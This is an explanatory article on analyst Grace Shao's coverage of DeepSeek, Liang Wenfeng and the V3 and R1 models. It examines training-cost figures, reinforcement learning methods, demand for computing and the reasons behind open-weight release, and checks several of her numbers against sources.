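# Grace Shao's AI Proem coverage of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and the R1 release

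## Who is Grace Shao, and what did she publish about DeepSeek?

Grace Shao is an analyst in Hong Kong who writes AI Proem, a newsletter on the strategy of AI companies, most of them Chinese. Since January 2025 she has written and spoken repeatedly about DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded and that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, finances. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value (Charles Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Shao, like many others, calls the change in attention and mood that followed the "DeepSeek moment". Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traced much of the next year's progress in Chinese open models back to it.

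Shao published a post about DeepSeek two weeks before R1 came out. Foreign newspapers have often quoted her since, and much of her fullest commentary came months after the release, so it is important to distinguish what she wrote at the time from what she added later.

### From newsroom to newsletter

Shao's family left Beijing for Vancouver when she was two, because her parents' employer, a Chinese bank, was setting up a North American branch. She moved back to Beijing at eleven, went to public school there, and returned to Canada at fifteen. She told this to a former classmate, Biyi (2025), in *More Than China Watcher*, where she described herself as permanently "in between".

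Shao studied finance, then worked briefly at a hedge fund. In Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, a podcast interview from July 2025, she said she realised at the fund that she was not good with numbers and preferred people and stories. She then studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a master's degree in journalism at Columbia. Her first reporting job was at CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, which hired her as a "foreign expert" because she held Canadian citizenship. Colleagues left her out of some meetings because she was a foreigner and others because she was Chinese. In 2019 she moved to CNBC, where she covered Asian business and technology from Singapore for about a year.

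She then worked in corporate communications at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, where she managed public relations and crises during what she calls its most tumultuous years. Afterwards she became a consultant. Her clients included Lenovo, PayPal, the video company Kuaishou, Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant, and the investment firms KKR and Primavera, according to NüVoices' *Grace Shao, China's AI boom and the myth of US-China race* (2025). She started AI Proem in the second half of 2024.

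### Why she calls herself an analyst

Shao no longer describes herself as a journalist. One reason she gave Biyi is that newsrooms in both China and the West became more political while she worked in them. Another is that her years with technology companies convinced her that, as a reporter, she had understood little about running one. She now writes "I think" where she would once have quoted someone else.

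This reflects Shao's view of objectivity. She holds that facts can be true but that everyone interprets them through upbringing, reading and company, so writers do better to disclose their background than to claim to have none. That is sensible for questions such as what DeepSeek meant for Chinese business, but it helps less with a training cost or a user count, which is right or wrong whoever reports it. She also says that her perspective "isn't actually technical", which is relevant when she explains how DeepSeek saved computing power. Her break with journalism isn't quite complete, since she still invites readers on her newsletter's page to think of it as "journalism, storytelling, analysis".

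On the same page, she describes how she earns money. Paying subscribers can book calls with her, hedge funds and banks hire her for private sessions, and she has spoken at investment conferences held by JP Morgan, UBS and Société Générale. She accepts sponsors and says her editorial decisions are independent of them. She says she has over ten thousand followers, concentrated in American technology, media and finance. Because she sells analysis of Chinese AI to investors, she benefits when their interest in it grows, and DeepSeek greatly increased that interest. She does not name DeepSeek as a client.

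Shao used to work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's, so this connection could affect her coverage. There is no clear sign that it biases her judgement. In February 2025 she wrote that R1 had arguably leapfrogged Alibaba to become the best model in China, which did not favour her former employer. In July, though, she chose Alibaba as her example of a Chinese company whose long-standing research had gone unnoticed before DeepSeek. Press coverage that quotes her doesn't always mention the job. *In the News*, on Shao's website, reprints a TIME passage that introduces her as a former Alibaba manager. It also reprints a Fortune passage in which she credits Alibaba, among others, for Hangzhou's pool of talent, but which introduces her only as the founder of an AI consultancy.

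She also has access to Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. In the summer of 2025, Tencent invited her to closed sessions for analysts. *Tencent's AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches* draws on what employees told her there about their decision to adopt DeepSeek's model. Such access gives her first-hand accounts, but from people with a reason to present the decision well.

### The two models

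A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters during training, and they usually measure that work in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, as the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich explained in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. This design is called a mixture of experts. The model contains many small sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few for each token. This takes a fraction of the computation per token that a conventional model of that size would need, although the whole model must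 still fit in memory.

A day after V3's release, The Decoder reported in *Deepseek's $5.6M Chinese LLM wonder shakes up the AI elite* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model alongside Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists were already discussing V3 when Shao wrote about it in early January, three weeks before the stock market reacted.

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3 and released it under the permissive MIT licence, according to Observer Research Foundation's *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*. "Open-weight" describes R1 more exactly than "open source", the term people often use, because anyone may download and run the trained parameters but the training data stay private. Users can read the written steps, known as the chain of thought,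 which Substack's *DeepSeek unstacked* lists among the first things a newcomer notices.

DeepSeek produced this behaviour mainly by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and rewarding what works. The company's technical report of January 2025 describes a first experiment, R1-Zero. The researchers took the base version of V3 and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for setting out the working in the required format. The researchers then scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

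score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem. The correct one earns 1 and the other three earn 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempt a little more probable and the wrong ones a little less. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the problem doesn't change the parameters. This method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, doesn't need a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do, or a person to write out or grade the steps.

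On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, though nobody had shown it how to reason. In a review of 2025 excerpted on Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. His quotation marks around "reasoning" are a fair caution, because the reward is based on the answer and doesn't guarantee that the written steps faithfully describe how the model reached it.

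R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the V3 base on a few thousand readable worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help assemble about 800,000 more examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek then went back to the V3 base, trained it on this collection, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. It used the same collection to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, a process called distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

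It therefore matters which model Shao means at a given date. For example, the $5.6 million training cost is for V3, though Substack's digest attributed it to R1.

### What she published, by date

Her output on DeepSeek and the questions around it begins on New Year's Day 2025.

- 1 January 2025: a piece on inference-time computing, meaning the computation that a model uses while it is answering. Reasoning models use a great deal of it.
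- 6 January: "DeepSeek V3 puts China AI on the global map". The title and date establish that she regarded V3 as an international event two weeks before R1. They don't establish her reasons.
- 14 January: a comparison of cloud computing in the two countries, written with JS Tan, a doctoral student at MIT and former Microsoft engineer. DeepSeek does not come up in it. Shao and Tan, in *Behind the AI Arms Race*, argued that the most advanced models could not exist without the cloud companies' computing infrastructure.
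- Around 20 January: a piece at the time of R1's release, in which, by her own account four weeks later, she predicted that Chinese AI applications would take off in 2025.
- 2 February: a note on inference demand and Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's parent company ByteDance.
- About 15 February: Shao, in *Why Tencent's Integration of DeepSeek Into its AI App*, discussed Tencent's decision to offer R1 in its little-used chatbot, Yuanbao. She judged it most likely that WeChat would adopt DeepSeek directly.
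- 16 February: WeChat had begun to test exactly that overnight, and Shao, in *Integration at the Speed of Light*, wrote the follow-up over Sunday lunch.
- By mid-May: an interview with the Big Technology Podcast on Chinese start-ups, open-source models, robotics and the shortage of chips.
- June: a long study of ByteDance, in which DeepSeek figures as the rival that took the spotlight.
- July: the Analyse Asia interview, her most detailed discussion of DeepSeek in this list.
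- 27 August: the NüVoices podcast, on how China and the United States put AI to use.
- 4 December: the conversation with Biyi, in which she complained that interviewers still ask whether DeepSeek merely copies.

Rest of World quoted Shao on what DeepSeek could do for Chinese electric cars, the South China Morning Post on how start-ups had been pivoting to consumer apps before R1, and Fortune on the pressure that open models put on AI laboratories everywhere. These quotations are weaker evidence of her views than her posts, because each is only a sentence or two that a reporter chose to suit a story.

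In their cloud comparison, published six days before R1, Shao and Tan treated large-scale computing as the foundation of AI and capital as a main constraint on it. They were in effect writing about capital expenditure, the money companies spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. They thought China's mix of private and state-owned cloud providers allowed more patient investment than American shareholders would, and that cheap power in the western provinces also helped. But they said China still trailed the United States in building data centres.

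The February posts best show how Shao handles numbers. To assess whether Tencent could afford to put DeepSeek into WeChat, she used an estimate from Consensus Crusher, a Chinese investment writer, that Tencent had ordered 100,000 to 200,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. If each chip serves 30 people at once, the order covers 3 to 6 million simultaneous users. At ChatGPT's ratio of about twenty daily users for each simultaneous user, that would be 60 to 120 million daily users. The chips would cost $2 billion, or $400 million a year over five years, which is less than 2% of Tencent's annual profit.

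The arithmetic is right and she credits the source. But the size of the order and the capacity of each chip are one outsider's estimates, the ratio of twenty comes from a different product in a different market, and the bill covers only the chips, not electricity or anything else. The calculation is a reasonable rough guide to whether Tencent could afford to run R1, but a poor basis for any exact claim about what that would cost.

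Her figures for Doubao are less reliable. In *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, published in June 2025, Shao gave the app both "over 60 million" and 110 million monthly users, citing the data firm QuestMobile for the second figure. A month later she told Analyse Asia that it had passed 400 million. In the June post she also equated one billion dollars with 80 billion yuan, about eleven times too many, and recalled a claim, which she dated to January, that Doubao had shown inference demand could rise a billion times. She reports 137-fold growth for Doubao in a year, a rate that would have to continue for more than four years to produce a billion-fold increase.

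These slips concern ByteDance and don't make her wrong about DeepSeek. They do suggest relying on her for what she claims to be good at, the business setting and companies' motives, and checking quantities in the original documents. The date of each account also matters. She gave the Analyse Asia interview six months after R1's release, a week before Shanghai's World AI Conference. By then, Chinese executives had told her how relieved they were that foreign newspapers were treating them as real businesses again. Her explanation in the interview of what DeepSeek changed draws on those conversations, which she could not have had when she wrote about V3 on 6 January.

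## How did she read DeepSeek's low training cost?

In July 2025 Shao told Analyse Asia that DeepSeek had challenged the belief that better AI always needs more chips and more money. She said engineering set the company apart, in a country short of chips and with its own way of funding start-ups. She also thought that cheaper models need not reduce demand for computing. She framed her post of 6 January 2025 about V3 around capital expenditure, and on 2 February, days after investors sold off Nvidia's shares for fear that demand would fall, she wrote that demand for inference could rise a billionfold.

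She quoted no training cost in the July interview, so the dispute over the $5.6 million figure doesn't directly refute her. But how far DeepSeek challenged beliefs about money depends on how much it actually saved.

### The sum behind $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours that each stage of training took on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for China with slower connections between chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

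(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) GPU-hours × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The result is an estimate of what the training would have cost someone who rented the chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, and pre-training took about 54 days.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released five months before V3. Meta used eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) on the better H100 chips, and its model's performance was comparable or worse.

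Outsiders can't audit DeepSeek's reported training hours, but they can check whether the number is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the size of the V3 model to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its $2.9 million cost estimate is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computing. The paper concluded that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws, the empirical rules that connect a model's size, its data and the computing it needs. This matters for Shao's claim because a lab that uses its chips more efficiently can still gain from having more of them.

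### Where the savings came from

Most of the gap with Llama seems to come from V3's mixture-of-experts design. V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. The comparison below adds Apertus, a Swiss model of conventional design whose figures appear in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

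| Model | Parameters used per token | Training text | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.79 million (H800) |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 30.84 million (H100) |

Training time rose roughly in line with the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses 10.9 times as many as V3 and took 11.1 times as many GPU hours to train. Apertus uses 1.9 times as many and took about 2.2 times as many hours. The models were trained on different chips, so the close match is partly luck.

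The design is hard to train well. If the routing step keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the system lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The weight of each chosen expert's output still depends on its original score, so the balancing interferes less with what the model computes.

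DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and less time to process. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, put the gain at somewhat less than double because developers convert only some of the numbers. DeepSeek said it was the first to prove that the method works on an extremely large model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) replied in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American labs had been using it for some time.

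DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow connections between chips. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data between chips because its experts sit on different ones. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software and scheduled the work so that chips transfer data while they calculate. Of all its methods, this one is most clearly a response to an export rule.

Compressing attention memory mainly saves money after training. To produce each token, a model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the conversation, so the store grows as the conversation gets longer. V3 instead keeps one short list of numbers per token, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, plus a small record of the token's position. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%. With less memory per user, the same hardware can serve more people. This helps explain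 DeepSeek's low prices, but it does little to explain the $5.576 million training cost.

### What the figure leaves out

The V3 report states that the sum covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", trial runs in which researchers change or remove one component to measure its effect. The sum also omits salaries and chip purchases. During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability into V3 from an early model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include the time spent building that model.

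Lambert thought the experiments probably used two to four times as much computing as the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would have cost another $11 million to $22 million. Even including them, V3 would have needed at most 14 million GPU-hours, less than half of what Meta used for Llama's final run alone.

Lambert guessed that running the whole company cost closer to $500 million a year, but admitted that he knew little about business costs in China. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well above $500 million on hardware over its history. They estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shares these servers with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading, so not all of the cost is DeepSeek's.

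Calling $1.6 billion the price of V3 is as misleading as calling $5.576 million the price of building DeepSeek. Chips last for years and serve many projects. Buying 2,048 H100s at the $30,000 market price Lambert gives would cost about $61 million, while renting a cluster that size for 54 days at DeepSeek's assumed rate would cost $5.3 million. The fair comparison is with other companies' final training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, which makes DeepSeek's run several times cheaper. Readers who compared $5.576 million with the billions that American companies raise were comparing a single training run with the budget of a whole business.

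DeepSeek first published a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides the cost by stage, again at $2 an hour: 101,000 GPU-hours for the R1-Zero experiment, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this comes on top of the cost of the base model, which it rounded to roughly $6 million. Without that rounding, the two together cost about $5.9 million. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

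In January 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek deliberately left how much computing R1 used out of its paper, because the number would reveal how many chips it had. The later figure gives that suspicion little support, because R1 took 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. However, the total again covers only the runs DeepSeek chose to count.

### Skill, scarcity and money

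In July 2024, a year before Shao's interview, a Chinese reporter asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise funds. "Money has never been the problem for us", he replied, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and he named the bans on shipments of advanced chips as the problem. His answer supports Shao on chips, but her account of funding doesn't fit DeepSeek, which had High-Flyer's money behind it. Her account better describes other Chinese start-ups. Investors wanted proof before they put money in, and many companies raised little until DeepSeek succeeded.

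She is right to credit skill more than necessity. By Liang's account, compressed attention began when a researcher who had studied how attention designs were evolving thought of an alternative, and a team then spent months making it work. It would save memory on any chip. Companies with plenty of chips also try to save computing power. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, which is smaller than V3, in 2.1 million H100 hours. Shao also told Analyse Asia that DeepSeek was not an anomaly and that other Chinese labs were catching up. One of them, MiniMax, spent about $530,000 on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 H800s for three weeks.

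Two things make the achievement a little less impressive. Developers everywhere need less computing each year for the same result, about a quarter of the previous year's amount by one estimate that Patel and colleagues cite. Over the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, that trend would account for a factor of about 1.8, which leaves most of the elevenfold gap unexplained. But Llama was a weak standard of comparison, since Liang himself considered its architecture two generations behind the best in efficiency. Some of V3's ability may also come from other companies' models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of pre-training.

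DeepSeek only partly challenged the belief in more chips and more money. Liang agreed with Shao about money and told the same reporter that "more investments do not equal more innovation". But he also called a chip ban his main problem, so he plainly believed that more chips would help. He estimated then that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing as the best foreign labs to get equal results, and attributed half of the handicap to model design and training and half to data. Greater efficiency was therefore partly a way of catching up. Vietnam Star reported that about a year after R1, DeepSeek's researchers still listed computing resources among their limitations compared with closed models such as Google's Gemini 3. DeepSeek showed that a company can come close to the frontier without the largest budget, but not that the companies with the largest budgets were wasting them.

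### Cheaper models and the demand for computing

Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* identifies the main fear behind the January sell-off as the idea that R1 needed far fewer chips to train or run. For chip sales to suffer, though, people would have to go on using about as much AI as before. Shao expected them to use much more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Total spending depends on both price and use:

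change in spending = change in price × change in use

If the price falls by 60%, to 0.4 of its old level, spending still rises as long as use grows more than 2.5 times.

In her June 2025 study of ByteDance, Shao reported that paid use of the Doubao models had grown 22-fold in a year while prices fell 60%. If both figures cover the same customers, spending rose almost ninefold (0.4 × 22). DeepSeek had helped start those price cuts in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba and others soon lowered their prices too. The cuts clearly didn't shrink the market, though not all the growth was a response to price, because ByteDance had only just launched the models, kept improving them and spent heavily on marketing.

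Reasoning models also increase demand for computation, because they usually need far more of it than an ordinary chatbot to answer the same question. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. R1 made reasoning cheaper per token but encouraged people to use more tokens.

The early evidence favoured Shao. Four days after the sell-off, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's models were already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They considered the Jevons paradox overhyped but closer to reality than a glut. On 26 February Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for the company's new Blackwell chips "extraordinary" (McKenna, 2025, *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*). Nvidia's record annual revenue, announced the same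 day, is weak evidence of DeepSeek's effect because nearly all of it came before R1.

Two days earlier Alibaba had promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, or $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years (Fortune, 2025). Trivium China's *Alibaba bets big on AI* (2025) compared this with about 376 billion yuan over the previous decade, which makes the new annual rate more than three times the old one. Trivium attributed the increase to DeepSeek's effect on Chinese opinion. But Alibaba's sales were also growing well, and its co-founder Jack Ma had just appeared at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Alibaba did not conclude that efficient models would let it build less, and in September its chief executive said it would spend more than the 380 billion (TechNode, 2025).

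American companies drew the same conclusion. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Amazon had budgeted $105 billion for capital expenditure in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the worry that models like DeepSeek's would reduce spending. Goldman Sachs forecast that AI companies might invest more than $500 billion in 2026, according to Capacity.

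These budgets are weaker evidence than they look because they reflect what executives expect, and companies can overbuild. A discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) in the week of the sell-off raised the possibility that lower costs would increase use and still leave investors with heavy losses along the way. Shao was right that demand would rise, and figures for actual use show this more convincingly. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reported that China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level of early 2024.

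### A billion times what, and by when?

Shao recalled the billionfold figure in June 2025, saying that demand "could indeed go up 1 billion times". Her wording suggests that she was endorsing a prediction already in circulation. She did not give a starting level or say whether she meant tokens, computation or money. She also gave no year, so the prediction cannot be proved wrong, however little demand grows.

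After the 137-fold growth that Shao reported in June 2025, Doubao's daily use reached 235 times its May 2024 level by October, according to Caixin Global (2025). TMTPost reported that it had passed 1,500 times that level by about June 2026, after growing more than tenfold in the latest year. A billionfold increase would still be more than 600,000 times larger. If use kept growing tenfold every year, Doubao would reach a billionfold increase in about 2032.

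By then it would be processing some 15 billion tokens a day for every person on Earth. That isn't strictly impossible, since software agents working around the clock could use far more than people typing questions, but it would require building many more machines. Even if the world's capacity to run AI models grew fivefold every year, a billionfold increase would take almost thirteen years.

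## How did she explain Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek's choices?

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public. When R1 came out, his only known interviews were two with the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Anyone who explains his motives, including Shao, depends heavily on those interviews. Much of what she says about him matches them, and where she goes further, she is usually generalising about Chinese founders of his age.

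### From trading to language models

Liang grew up in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He studied AI at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and by 2008 was convinced that it would change the world. In the first Waves interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) reported that after graduating Liang rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until he succeeded in finance. He founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 it had grown to about 100 billion yuan.

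High-Flyer had 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, the year it set up an AI company. In 2021 it invested a billion yuan in a supercomputer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By early 2022 regulators were putting growing pressure on its trading. That January it publicly denied that funds like it had caused a fall in Chinese shares, according to Jiang, Cao and colleagues in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative*. On 11 April 2023 the fund announced that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Liang made it a separate company because the work had no direct connection with finance.

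Shao dislikes the legend that Liang foresaw all this. In *China's leading AI startups*, an AI Proem post from about March 2025, she wrote that he bought the chips after a very profitable year, for trading and for his hobby of training language models. When he found that trading needed few of the chips, he turned to the models. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, also described the company as a hobby that grew.

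Liang's own account only partly supports this explanation. He compared the supercomputer to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play, which sounds like a hobby. But he also said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing. High-Flyer had also started its AI company two years before buying the supercomputer. So he seems to have had a direction in mind, even if he couldn't foresee the outcome. But he gave this account in 2023, when ChatGPT had made the purchase look wise and he was trying to recruit people.

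The same post explains why Hangzhou produced the "six little dragons", a group of AI and robotics start-ups that includes DeepSeek. Shao, who spent about nine months at Alibaba's campus there, gives five reasons:

- strong government support
- a large pool of talent
- a culture of entrepreneurship and very long hours
- established technology and manufacturing companies
- a location close to Shanghai's capital and customers but far from Beijing's regulators

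She calls the city's government "responsive yet non-intrusive". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* gives officials a larger role, crediting decades of support from provincial, city and district governments. It also describes a system that Zhejiang Province introduced in 2019, under which senior officials work closely with the heads of industry associations.

In DeepSeek's case, the talent pool is her most convincing reason, since Zhejiang University alumni, including Liang, founded three of the six companies. Her evidence for government support is weaker, because the increase she cites in the city's fund, from 49 billion to 50.2 billion yuan, was small and came after R1. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that wanted to build language models, paid for DeepSeek's early work, and most cities with a good university and a helpful government don't have a fund like that.

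### Why give the models away?

In AI Proem's *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?*, Shao recalled writing in March 2025 about the "personal and mission drivers" behind Liang's choice of open release. In July she gave Analyse Asia a longer list of reasons. She said Liang wants to attract the best researchers, wants Chinese innovators to lead, and believes that technology improves when people share it. She also said Chinese founders in general want to prove that they don't copy and need other companies' distribution.

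Liang did give talent as a reason. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he told Waves in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that researchers feel accomplished when others follow their work, and that sharing earns the company respect. He thought hard problems attracted the best people even more.

On Shao's podcast, Differentiated Understanding, Tiezhen Wang explained how open-sourcing helps labs hire (*The reasons to open-source and the future of AI bootstrapping*, 2026). Wang used to work with Asian researchers at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Engineers at large companies often can't show outsiders their work, so they lose the publication record they would need for a university career. If a lab publishes its models and papers with names attached, its engineers keep that record and can move between business and academia. Wang said some companies release models mainly to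 keep their researchers happy.

Liang also gave the philosophical reason himself, and the dates make it more credible. In May 2023, when DeepSeek had only just got its name, he told Waves that he wanted to share most of its training results. He said that even a small app should be able to use large models cheaply, and that a few companies shouldn't monopolise the technology. A year later he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised not to abandon it. He had also said in 2023, though, that sharing could be combined with selling.

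Shao's patriotic explanation for why DeepSeek publishes its results uses an idea that Liang gave as a reason for doing basic research. He said in 2024 that China should become a contributor after decades of living off other countries' inventions, and that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation. Extending the idea to publication is reasonable, because an invention is weak evidence of originality if nobody can inspect it.

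She goes further and says that founders born in the 1980s and 1990s have a chip on their shoulder because people called the previous generation copycats. Liang showed no such resentment in either interview. He said DeepSeek's V2 model was quite ordinary by American standards and had surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company made it. Shao is making an inference about a generation, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Liang's motive.

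Her commercial argument is that founders expect language models to become interchangeable products that compete on price, while the profits go to whatever people build on top of them. Start-ups also struggle to reach Chinese consumers, who do nearly everything inside a few large apps. A start-up that gives its model away can reach those apps' users, as DeepSeek did when Tencent put R1 into WeChat. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* added that other companies then run the model on their own chips, which helps a lab that is short of chips.

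Liang had said something similar. In 2024 he wanted other companies to build business and consumer products on DeepSeek's models and saw no need for DeepSeek to build such products itself. He also thought keeping a disruptive technology secret protects a company only for a while. But he did not call models commodities. He expected specialised companies to keep improving them, and he thought DeepSeek's real protection was his team's ability to innovate.

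By 2026 Liang had apparently moved closer to Shao's view. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, which he has not confirmed, he says companies building large models can't possibly take most of the profit, because a rival needs only time and money to catch up. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates selected answers from it.

When other companies distribute a model, they may keep the revenue. Shao's post on open models cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which 83% of enterprises preferred open models and only 21% would pay extra for closed ones. That helps a free model spread but makes it hard to charge for anything. Wang told her that cloud companies were earning money from models they had not made, and that Moonshot and MiniMax, two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, had responded with more restrictive licences.

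### Research first, revenue later

Shao told Analyse Asia that Chinese labs push harder than American ones to bring products to market. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human abilities, is everyone's "holy grail", she said, but it drives people in Silicon Valley much more.

This doesn't fit what Liang told Waves in interviews. In 2023 he said, "We're going to do AGI", and admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the research. When Waves compared China's seven large-model start-ups in 2024, DeepSeek was the only one without consumer products. ChinaTalk contrasted DeepSeek with Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models and sells cloud services to the people who use them, and with the start-up 01.AI, which released one model openly but planned to build its business on proprietary ones.

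Liang's comments support Shao's generalisation about Chinese companies, though he treated DeepSeek as the exception. He complained in 2024 that they had spent thirty years making money and neglecting innovation, and he presented DeepSeek as an attempt to do the opposite.

She doesn't make that exception clear. Her March post names only Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun as purely devoted to model research and AGI, and omits DeepSeek, which perhaps has the best claim to that description. The confusion is partly because she uses "pragmatic" in two senses. In the interview it sometimes means getting the most out of scarce chips, which describes DeepSeek very well, and sometimes means selling quickly, which did not describe DeepSeek at all in 2024.

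Her description of cautious Chinese investors matches Liang's early experience. He told Waves in 2023 that the venture capitalists he approached wanted products soon and a way to cash out. High-Flyer's money let him do without them.

In 2026 Liang changed his mind about outside money. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first external round, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI fund 1 billion, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026). The state fund supplied only about 2% of the round, which gives some support to Shao's complaint, in her December 2025 conversation with Biyi, that interviewers still attribute Chinese advances to government control and subsidies.

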